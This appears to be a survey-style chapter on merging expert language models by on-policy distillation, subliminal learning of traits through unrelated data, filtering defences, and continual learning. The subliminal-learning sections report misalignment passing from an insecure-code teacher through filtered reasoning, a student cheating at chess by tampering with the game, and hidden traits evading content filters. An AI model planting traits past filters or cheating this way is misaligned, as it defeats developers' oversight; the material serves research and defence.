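The method also suits large organizations, because a team can change its rewards or restart a failed run without disturbing the other experts, whereas restarting a mixed RL run means training every domain again from the beginning. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models whose developers have adopted some form of the method.

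### Comparison with other ways of combining skills

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with the main alternatives. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on a broad set of examples, then used RL to train three copies of it as experts in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then tried to combine all three skills in one model. The table gives average scores in per cent for each domain. The last column gives the share of the experts' gains that the combined model kept, averaged over the domains.

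| Model | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Gain kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Each expert in its own domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100 |
| Plain averaging of weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
| Adding the experts' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 85.7 |
| RL on one domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 77.5 |
| Imitating the experts' attempts | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82.4 |
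| RL on all domains mixed | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 93.7 |

Plain averaging did badly, as expected, since averaging three experts keeps only a third of each one's changes. Training on one domain after another caused forgetting, and the mathematics score fell while the model was trained on software engineering. Imitation matched the experts at following instructions but kept only 65 per cent of the gain in software engineering. Exposure bias may be the reason, because software engineering tasks can run to 50 turns, which gives a student many chances to reach situations it did not see in training.

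The evidence that distillation beats mixed RL is weaker. Distillation led by 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software engineering, where the lead amounts to eight of 500 tasks in a single evaluation. The last column makes the lead look bigger because it divides by the experts' gains, which were only nine points in mathematics.

Ma and colleagues also report that distillation took far fewer attempts than mixed RL. It reached the experts' level with about 25,000 attempts at following instructions and 30,000 at software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But each expert had already used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts in its own training, so distillation saves attempts only if the developer already has the experts.

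*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes five experts built from Qwen3-4B-Base, in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and agent work. Averaged over nine tests, the distilled student scored 61.6, mixed RL 61.2, and the best weight merge 61.0. That merge discarded small changes and followed the majority direction. Plain averaging of the weights scored 53.7. Mixed RL took 58.3 per cent of the computing time needed to train the five experts and distil them, so distillation is hard to justify by these test scores alone.

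Mixed RL damaged a skill that the nine tests did not measure. When each model judged whether its own attempts were correct, with the full reasoning in view, the shared starting model averaged 83.3, the distilled student 81.0 and the mixed-RL model 58.1. *To Mix or To Merge* therefore recommends separate experts where self-checking matters or the experts already exist, and mixed RL where computing power is limited.

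How much of the experts' gains a student keeps also depends on how the distillation is done. *D^3-MOPD* reports that ordinary multi-teacher distillation closed 63 per cent of the gap between a student and its four experts, and 97 per cent when a scheduler kept shifting training towards the domains with the most left to learn. Ma and colleagues applied multi-teacher distillation to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, and the student beat its teachers on five of seven tests. Its largest loss was 2.2 points, on a test of following instructions.

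A student can beat a teacher because one expert's skill can help in another's domain, but matching the teachers limits how much the student can improve. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) therefore describes a round of mixed RL after the distillation. The formula in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an outcome reward to the teacher's grade. Ma and colleagues repeated the cycle by training new mathematics and instruction experts from the merged student and distilling again, and the share of the original gain rose from 93.7 to 98.6 per cent.

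Distillation can also restore skills that a model loses during its own training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model that goes through several stages of RL, each of which can weaken skills learned in earlier ones. In the last stage, copies of the model saved at the end of each earlier stage serve as teachers. The model attempts prompts from those stages, and the matching copy grades its attempts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". According to *UI-MOPD* (2026), Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the same method between RL stages.

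### Why the teacher should be a close relative

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics expert with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, the student's average mathematics score fell slightly, from 50.0 to 48.6 per cent. In a version of the method that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the final score was below 1 per cent.

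Their original experts had all started from the same weights as the student. At the start of training, the per-token divergence between student and teacher was about 0.04 nats for the related teacher and 0.19 for the outside one. The teacher scores text that the student generates. If the teacher would rarely have generated such text itself, it gives low scores to sound steps as well as mistaken ones, so the scores don't indicate which steps the student should change.

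Li and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Their student model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, shares a starting point with the teacher Polaris-7B but not with the teacher Light-R1-14B. Light-R1-14B is better at math than Polaris-7B, but it produced a much weaker student. They also measured how many of the 16 most likely next tokens the teacher and student shared. The overlap started higher and grew during training with related teachers, but stayed flat or shrank with unrelated ones.

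Teachers may also differ in what they correct. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared larger teachers with teachers related to the student that had been trained by RL. The related teachers' strongest corrections tended to fall at the start of sentences and on steps that manage the reasoning, such as going back to check. The larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on digits and technical details, and students learned little from these corrections, although the larger teachers scored higher on the tests.

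Hong and colleagues stress that each correction changes what the student writes next, and so what the teacher grades next. A weak student may copy a habit such as writing "wait" without being able to continue sensibly. Its attempts then get worse, and the teacher's grades become less useful. Training the student on the teacher's own text first helped prevent this. That training hardly raised test scores at the time, but the on-policy stage that followed worked much better.

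An outside teacher can still succeed. In an experiment described below, Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B almost everything the larger model could do on familiar tests. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* notes that Qwen's developers had used larger Qwen models to teach smaller ones by on-policy distillation. If Qwen3-8B was one of those students, its habits were already similar to Qwen3-32B's, whereas Ma and colleagues' freshly fine-tuned student had no such similarity to its outside teacher.

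### Teachers trained by imitation or by reinforcement

A shared starting point may help less if the teacher has since changed a lot. SFT usually changes a model more than RL does, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Train4Merge* whether this difference affects teaching. They trained pairs of teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one by SFT and one by RL, and chose versions with similar scores. Each teacher then taught a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

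The clearest difference was in operating a phone through its screen, where the starting model solved 17.7 per cent of the tasks. The researchers also trained a third teacher for this task, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The distance is the length of the total change in the teacher's weights.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's score | Distance moved | Best student's score | Gain recovered |
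|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 22.8 | 2.27 | 19.9 | 44% |
| SFT, then RL | 23.4 | 1.77 | 21.4 | 65% |
| RL | 23.4 | 0.53 | 24.2 | 115% |

The last two teachers had the same score but produced different students, which supports the idea that distance matters. The RL-trained teachers again produced better students on geometry problems and on locating items on a screen, though by less than one point each. When three teachers of the same kind taught a single student all three skills, the student averaged 60.0 per cent with RL-trained teachers and 59.0 per cent with SFT-trained teachers.

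These differences are based on small numbers. The phone test had 351 attempts, so the gap between the best and worst students is 15 successes, and the percentages of gain recovered are calculated from teacher gains of only about 20 successes. Huang and colleagues also picked the best version of each student using the same tests that they report, which tends to inflate every score. In a smaller comparison in mathematics, Li and colleagues found that SFT-trained and RL-trained models related to the student were about equally good teachers. They also report that in large-scale training, students often fail to recover the full skill of an SFT-trained teacher.

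Both results could hold if the outcome depends on how far SFT moved the teacher, since a short run on familiar text moves it less than a long run on unfamiliar text. DeepSeek-V4's experts train by SFT on data for their own domains and then by RL, like the middle teacher in the table. Ma and colleagues do most of the SFT once, before the experts separate, so the student shares that training.

### Does the student inherit more than the trained skills?

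Ma and colleagues tested their merged student only in the domains where its teachers had trained. Each teacher may also have had useful skills outside its own domain, since RL in one subject can improve performance in another. In *To Mix or To Merge*, for example, the mathematics expert scored 58.5 per cent on a graduate science test, while the science expert scored 53.8. The merged student, which was taught by the science expert on science prompts, scored 55.2. A weight merge of the same experts scored 57.6, so assigning teachers by subject may have lost some of the mathematics expert's skill in science, though this is one test and the gaps are small.

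Li and colleagues found that a student can learn an ability from a closely related teacher even when the subject never comes up during distillation. Students that practised only on mathematics prompts came close to the teacher's score in programming, and those that practised on programming or science prompts came close to its score in mathematics. With an unrelated teacher, students improved mainly on the kind of task they practised.

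The same breadth can do harm. JustRL-1.5B, a teacher that is good at mathematics but worse at science than its student, lowered the student's science score even when all the prompts were about mathematics. When Li and colleagues combined it with a teacher that was strong in science, giving JustRL a larger share of the prompts lowered the student's scores in science, programming and following instructions towards JustRL's own, an effect they call a seesaw.

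In another combination, giving more prompts to the designated mathematics expert made the student worse at mathematics. The "science" teacher was also very good at mathematics and was more closely related to the student, so the extra mathematics prompts replaced teaching from the more effective model. A teacher evidently influences the student beyond its assigned subject and can pass on unintended traits in the same way, so developers need to know how their experts behave outside their specialities.

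#### Harder problems

In November 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues published the most direct test of what students fail to learn from their teachers, in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. They then trained one copy, the teacher, by RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and a second copy, the student, learned from the teacher on problems of the same lengths. The student acquired 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement at those lengths, but only 76 to 86 per cent on problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither copy had practised.

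The outcome was worse on real mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B by RL, each on a different set of mathematics problems, then used each one to teach a fresh copy. On two familiar tests, of school mathematics and ordinary competition problems, these students reached 97.1 per cent of their teachers' scores. On three harder competition tests, they scored an average of 8.6 points below the original model. Students that learned from several teachers at once lost 11.2 points, and models trained by mixed RL lost 15.7.

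The researchers defined a test as familiar if every RL-trained teacher kept more than 97 per cent of the starting model's score on it. On each of the harder tests, at least one teacher kept 97 per cent or less, so some loss among the teachers follows from the definition. The teachers lost 11.4 points on these tests, and their students lost 8.6, about three quarters as much.

That proportion is close to the share of the teacher's gain that passed to the student in the arithmetic experiment, and it fits Li and colleagues' results. Outside the trained problems, a student seems to take on most of a related teacher's gains and losses. The smaller loss may be connected with smaller changes to the weights, since the students' weights in Wang and colleagues' experiments moved about 55 per cent as far as those of models trained by RL. This advantage may also depend on the teacher, because Shen and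 colleagues, whose student had a much larger outside teacher, found that distillation moved the weights further than RL did.

Wang and colleagues tested whether students lost ability only by copying teachers that had lost it too. As the teacher, they used Qwen3-32B, which did better than Qwen3-8B on most of the tests, including the harder ones. The student reached 99.3 per cent of this teacher's score on the familiar tests. On the harder ones it ended 3.0 points below its own starting level, so narrow practice had not passed on the teacher's ability there.

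The student beat its starting score on all five tests when one tenth of the school mathematics problems were replaced with problems from OpenR1, a more varied collection. On the two AIME competitions, it was as likely as its teacher to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. A second remedy is to add prompts from another subject and have the original model grade them. With coding prompts, this raised the AIME 2025 score of a student taught by an RL-trained relative from 60.8 to 67.5 per cent, and lowered its school mathematics score by only 0.2 points. The remedy is only partial, because it improved scores on five of eight tests outside the trained subject matter.

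These experiments used narrower training data than a company would, and Qwen3-8B was already good at competition mathematics, so training on school problems could reduce its skill a lot. A developer with ten experts and a wide range of prompts should see less of the problem. Using a larger model may not be enough to remove it, because Wang and colleagues saw the limitation again in a small trial with a model of 235 billion weights.

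#### Tasks that need two experts

A merged model is most useful if it can apply several experts' skills to the same task. Wang and colleagues taught student models pairs of skills, using a strong outside teacher for each skill, and tested them on tasks that required both. The students reached about 96 per cent of their teachers' scores on the separate skills, but scored 18 to 24 per cent below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

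One student learned coding and the reading of long documents. It improved at both, but its score on questions about large bodies of code stayed at 44 per cent, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Another student learned coding and the use of tools, and its success rate at repairing real software rose only from 6.6 to 8.1 per cent. A third learned mathematics and the reading of long documents. Its score rose from 55.4 to 60.6 per cent on one combined test and fell from 50.9 to 49.8 on the other.

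This resembles the earlier finding that a model can learn each step and still fail to combine them. In those experiments, RL usually needed some practice on combined tasks before it could help, and the student models here had none. Mixed RL didn't solve the problem either, averaging about one point below distillation on the combined tasks.

The ranking was different in a much simpler setting. Wang and colleagues taught a very small network two arithmetic operations, then tested whether it could apply one after the other, which it had never practised. Distilled students improved quickly and then stayed at about 80 to 90 per cent. A model trained by mixed RL after a short period of SFT learned more slowly but overtook them. The researchers suggest that RL may do better when a model can learn a task well from an automatic check, because a distilled student learns only from its teachers and is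 limited by their imperfections.

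## Traits and abilities that pass through unrelated data

In one of the distillation experiments above, a student that practised only on mathematics prompts came close to its teacher's score in programming. Some of this is unsurprising because the two subjects overlap. But a student can also pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

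### Owls and number sequences

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before every conversation, that tells it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in a strict format.
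4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining sequences. This is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal in many different wordings.

The student names owls far more often than it otherwise would. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favorite. These figures cover owls and other favorites, including trees. The 12 per cent comes from a control student that also trained on numbers, which makes it a better comparison than the model's rate before training, because training on any numbers might change a model's answers.

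Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested whether a preference for cats passed from teacher to student, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with baselines of 3.1 per cent for the original model and 2.9 per cent for the control student.

Cloud and colleagues got the same effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. They also trained a model on insecure code to make a misaligned teacher, one that behaves harmfully in ways its developers did not intend. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to write code with security holes also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not show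 this change, so the misaligned models may have been learning something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without warning.

The misaligned teacher then wrote reasoning for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher had a similar effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

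The trait usually passes only between closely related models. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden meaning, such as a code for "owl", because any capable model should be able to learn from that. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

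### Learning digits from noise

The same method passes on an ability in a much smaller network. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment 100 times. Their network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through two hidden layers and produces 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning.

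The teacher network has ten outputs for digits and three extra outputs. It trains on 50,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, and only the digit outputs count towards the loss. The extra outputs still change, because the network computes them from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before training and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It is never given images of digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

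The students classified 55.28 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. The experiment goes further than an older one by Hinton and colleagues, in which a student learned to recognize the digit 3 without seeing any 3s, but did see the other digits and the teacher's digit outputs for them.

Li and colleagues used a slightly different network and changed one condition at a time.

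| Student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Different starting weights | 9.52 |
| Same start, only the weights of the extra outputs trained | 8.37 |
| Same start, only the shared layers trained | 73.11 |
| No training | 8.37 |

The ability therefore passes through the shared layers. The student's digit outputs depend on those layers through random weights that this training never adjusts, and the teacher started with the same weights. When the student's shared layers change in roughly the same way as the teacher's, its digit outputs start to give sensible answers. A student that starts with different random weights doesn't have this match with the teacher. Noise also worked better than real digit images, and Li and colleagues attribute this to noise exercising more of the network.

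### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights to θ₀ + d, where d is a small vector. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, computed at θ₀ for the inputs the student trains on. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by about Jd before the student trains.

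The student tries to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)‖²,

where f(θ) stands for the outputs. At θ₀ the gradient of this error is approximately −JᵀJd, so one downhill step of size η changes the student's weights by

Δθ = ηJᵀJd.

The product of this step with d is

d · Δθ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on those inputs unchanged.

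In a network with two weights and one output, where J = (1, 2) and d = (0.3, −0.1), Jd is 0.1 and the student's step is η times (0.1, 0.2). The first weight moves towards the teacher's value and the second moves away from it, but the step's dot product with d is η × (0.03 − 0.02), which is positive.

The argument so far concerns only the weights. To extend it to behavior, the theorem assumes that d came from one small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Moving along d lowers that loss, so to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise it. The student therefore gets no worse at predicting the sentence, and usually gets slightly better, by imitating the teacher on something else.

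The guarantee does not extend to a full training run, because the Jacobian changes over thousands of steps and the teacher's total movement need not point down the gradient of its loss at the student's position. In an online discussion, Cloud and colleagues add that the theorem covers students that match the teacher's outputs directly, on unfiltered data, whereas their language models learned from filtered samples of text. A commenter objected that the theorem also allows a step almost perpendicular to d, which would transfer almost nothing. One of the researchers agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone.

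If the student and teacher have different ancestors, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd for some small d, and the product could have either sign. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in that case, so the evidence that transfer usually fails comes from experiments.

At every step of a training run in the digit network, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed in direction on 78 per cent of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. When the researchers removed the helpful component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent. In this network, the ability therefore came from small helpful components that added up over many steps.

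### A preference as a single direction

Transfer between language models needs a further explanation, because a sampled number conveys much less than a full set of outputs. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. They compute the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its internal activity with the owl or cat prompt and its activity with a neutral prompt.

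Removing the vector from the teacher's activity while keeping the prompt stopped the teacher's numbers from passing on the preference. Adding the vector without the prompt was enough to pass it on. Training gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences whose vectors worked best when added directly tended to pass most strongly to students. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

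This could explain why the teacher and student must be related models. A vector that makes a model talk about owls also affects which numbers it chooses, in ways that depend on chance details of that model's training. A student from the same base can reproduce the numbers by learning the vector, but in a model from a different base the same numbers don't correspond to owls.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* disputes part of this account. It reports that students imitate a steering vector if the researchers steered the teacher with one, but not if they prompted the teacher. Blank and colleagues found a vector in students of prompted teachers too, though they acknowledge that it doesn't explain the whole effect. The two papers agree more closely on the importance of accidental, model-specific structure. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer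 2.7 times stronger in Gemma and 1.8 times stronger in Llama. Because random noise has no meaning, this increase is hard to explain if the signal depends on what the numbers mean.

### An artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 65,536. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

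Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can pick up more from its teacher when its training is restricted. Transfer was typically absent with full fine-tuning, but LoRA or a penalty on change could make it strong. The researchers suggest that restrictions favor simple solutions. A student with all its weights free can learn the teacher's habits with numbers directly, while a restricted one may have to find a single change, such as a shift towards owls, that accounts for many small habits at once.

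The digit network doesn't fit this pattern, because it passes on an ability when all its shared weights are free to change. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also seems to matter more in language models. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with optimizers that rescale the update for each weight, whereas Cloud and colleagues' digit network learned with any optimizer. The digit network therefore shows clearly that an ability can pass this way, but it isn't a reliable guide to when this will happen in a language model.

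Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it could still be harmful, because LoRA is widely used. It is unclear how much passes between models in large training runs that update every weight. It is also unclear which kind of training produced the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends heavily on the prompt. They trained a Qwen student with its usual system prompt ("You are Qwen..."). Its answers contained "wolf" 50.4 per cent of the time with that prompt, but only 12.9 per cent with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. A safety test could easily miss such a trait if its system prompt differs from the one in the training data.

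### From preferences to abilities

When Cloud and colleagues first described the effect, a commenter guessed that it could bring out behavior a model already had but could not teach anything new. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task no model could have seen. The researchers made a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task from this text, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on it.

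The teacher's predictions had an R² of 0.92 and the student's had 0.38, where R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. A simple linear formula fitted to the real data scored 0.27, so the student had learned something beyond the rough trend. A student trained on the teacher's text alone, without its probabilities, scored 0.00, but all its answers had the required form of four numbers, compared with 0.1 per cent of the original model's.

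The original model counted letters in a list of words with 27.3 per cent accuracy. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 59.8 per cent, and this time it needed only the text of those answers. Nemotron, a model from another family, learned nothing about counting from such answers, though it learned the task well from direct practice.

A single steering vector does not fully reproduce these abilities. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best vector to add at one layer of the original model. On the random network, this vector scored 0.39, about the same as the student. When they shifted every input by a half, the vector's score fell to 0.11, but the student's fell only to 0.29. Vectors at several layers might do better, so this result is mainly evidence against the simplest version of Blank and colleagues' account.

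The table compares the results of *Beyond Owls* with Li and colleagues' results for cats. The last column is the student's gain over the baseline as a share of the teacher's gain.

| What passed to the student | Baseline | Teacher | Student | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming cats as favorite animal (%) | 3.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 101% |
| Cheating at chess (%) | 10.9 | about 100 | 58.3 | 53% |
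| Counting letters (%) | 27.3 | 95.2 | 59.8 | 48% |
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name (%) | 0.0 | 95.5 | 23.5 | 25% |

The baseline is the original model in all but two cases. For the random network, it is the score for always guessing the average, and for French, it is the rate with male names. In the chess task, the model plays a strong chess program and can win only by tampering with the game. The student had trained only on number sequences from a teacher steered to cheat. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

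The simple preference passed completely and the more complicated traits passed partly, though the experiments used different models and methods. König, Kazmi and colleagues measured transfer more systematically in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered teachers by varying amounts, trained students on harmless data and tested them on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama-2, it was 0.25 to 0.32 once the steering passed a threshold.

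The results above come from settings in which transfer worked, but it does not always work. *Subliminal Steering (2026)* reports that prompting the teacher had a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and that a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans", did not transfer. Cloud and colleagues could not pass on a tendency to seek wealth.

### Why text needs so much more data

Dubiński and colleagues needed 90,000 number sequences to pass on the French habit using the teacher's probabilities, but 4.5 million using text alone, and the effect was weaker. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a known steering vector so they could measure how closely the student's vector matched it. A few hundred sequences with full probabilities were enough for an almost exact match, but a student given only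 the numbers the teacher happened to write fell well short even after tens of thousands.

For a language model, the first step on full probabilities moves the student along JᵀΛJd instead of JᵀJd, where the matrix Λ comes from the model's probabilities. The step's dot product with d is still never negative, but the step favors the parts of d that have a large effect on the number sequences. Further training gradually recovers the rest. If each step closes 10 per cent of a part's remaining gap, that part is 65 per cent recovered after ten steps. At 0.1 per cent per step, it is only 1 per cent recovered after ten steps and needs thousands of steps to recover.

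Sampled numbers add random error, which long training amplifies in the parts that are slow to recover. More data averages this error out. New replies to the same prompts helped as much as new prompts did, so the extra data seems to be needed to reduce error, not to provide more information about the trait.

Developers who merge specialist models by distillation often train the student to match the teacher's probabilities and prefer teachers related to the student. Both choices help unwanted traits, as well as wanted skills, pass to the student.

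### What filtering can remove

Filters can remove content they recognize, such as mentions of owls, wrong answers or openly malicious reasoning. Filtering is worthwhile because a student also learns from the explicit content of its data. But the data in the experiments had already passed such filters. Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden trait by reading many examples and by asking language models to identify it, but neither method worked reliably.

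Removing statements that favor a trait doesn't prevent the trait from passing to students, even when the training data is ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That (2026)* describes teachers that paraphrased text while keeping its meaning. In students trained on the paraphrases, a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

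Filtering can stop a trait from passing through unrelated data if the filter uses more information than the meaning of the text. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect, but a developer has to know which trait to look for. Cloud and colleagues' suggestion that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle" is right about filters that judge only meaning.

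Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the student's weights instead. They have one teacher write datasets for several tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy similarly, while useful skills should vary with the task. Their method therefore favors directions in which the average change is large relative to the variance across copies. If three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction and by 5, 1 and 9 in another, the ratio of mean to variance is 150 for the first and about 0.5 for the second. The method therefore favors the first direction, even though the average change is larger in the second.

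Removing the first kind of direction suppressed animal preferences with little loss of skill at the tasks. Pushing the weights much further along it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with small LoRA additions. The method always returns some direction, which might be a useful skill that all the tasks share. Someone therefore has to examine the direction before removing it.

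A developer can also test the teacher before using its data and record which model generated which data. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's would block most of the transfer seen so far, but in the distillation experiments such teachers were often worse at passing on the skills the developer wanted.

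## Pooling what many deployed copies learn

In most of the experiments so far, developers decided what each copy of a model would practise before release. After release, copies work on many real tasks, but each copy usually loses what it has learned when the session ends. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from such experience. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the lack of it holds AI back, and that progress could be very fast once developers achieve it, because copies can share what they learn.

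### Patel's argument

Patel has spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rates them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves, but the models don't improve from one session to the next. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Patel says nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

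If models could learn on the job, he expects their copies to spread through the economy and learn from different kinds of work. Unlike people, they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. It might then become superintelligent quite quickly without any further improvement in its algorithms. The argument has three premises:

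- each copy learns on the job;
- developers can combine what the copies learn;
- lessons from one job help with others.

Without the third premise, pooling could still produce one model that does every job as well as the copy with the most experience in that job. Such a model would be very valuable but would still have to learn any new kind of job from scratch.

Patel has since qualified his claims. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with rivals copying each advance, and thinks reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. He also cites researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could work and then bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from them through batch distillation. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he acknowledges that merging many users' separately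 trained weights may be harder than updating one user's, though he expects a solution eventually.

### What one agent learns from a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve over a series of related tasks in six domains. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused, so it scores higher if it remembers what earlier queries revealed. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

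Rising rewards alone would not prove learning, since later questions may be easier. The researchers therefore compare each system's average reward when it keeps its history with its average reward when it starts every question afresh:

gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where r_max is the highest possible average. Like the measure in *The Generalization Spectrum*, this is a share of the largest possible gain. The table gives the average gain over the six domains for systems built on two of the models.

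| Model | How the system keeps its experience | Gain (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarizes long histories | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 | 18.4 |
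| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which summarizes long histories | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8 | 14.3 |

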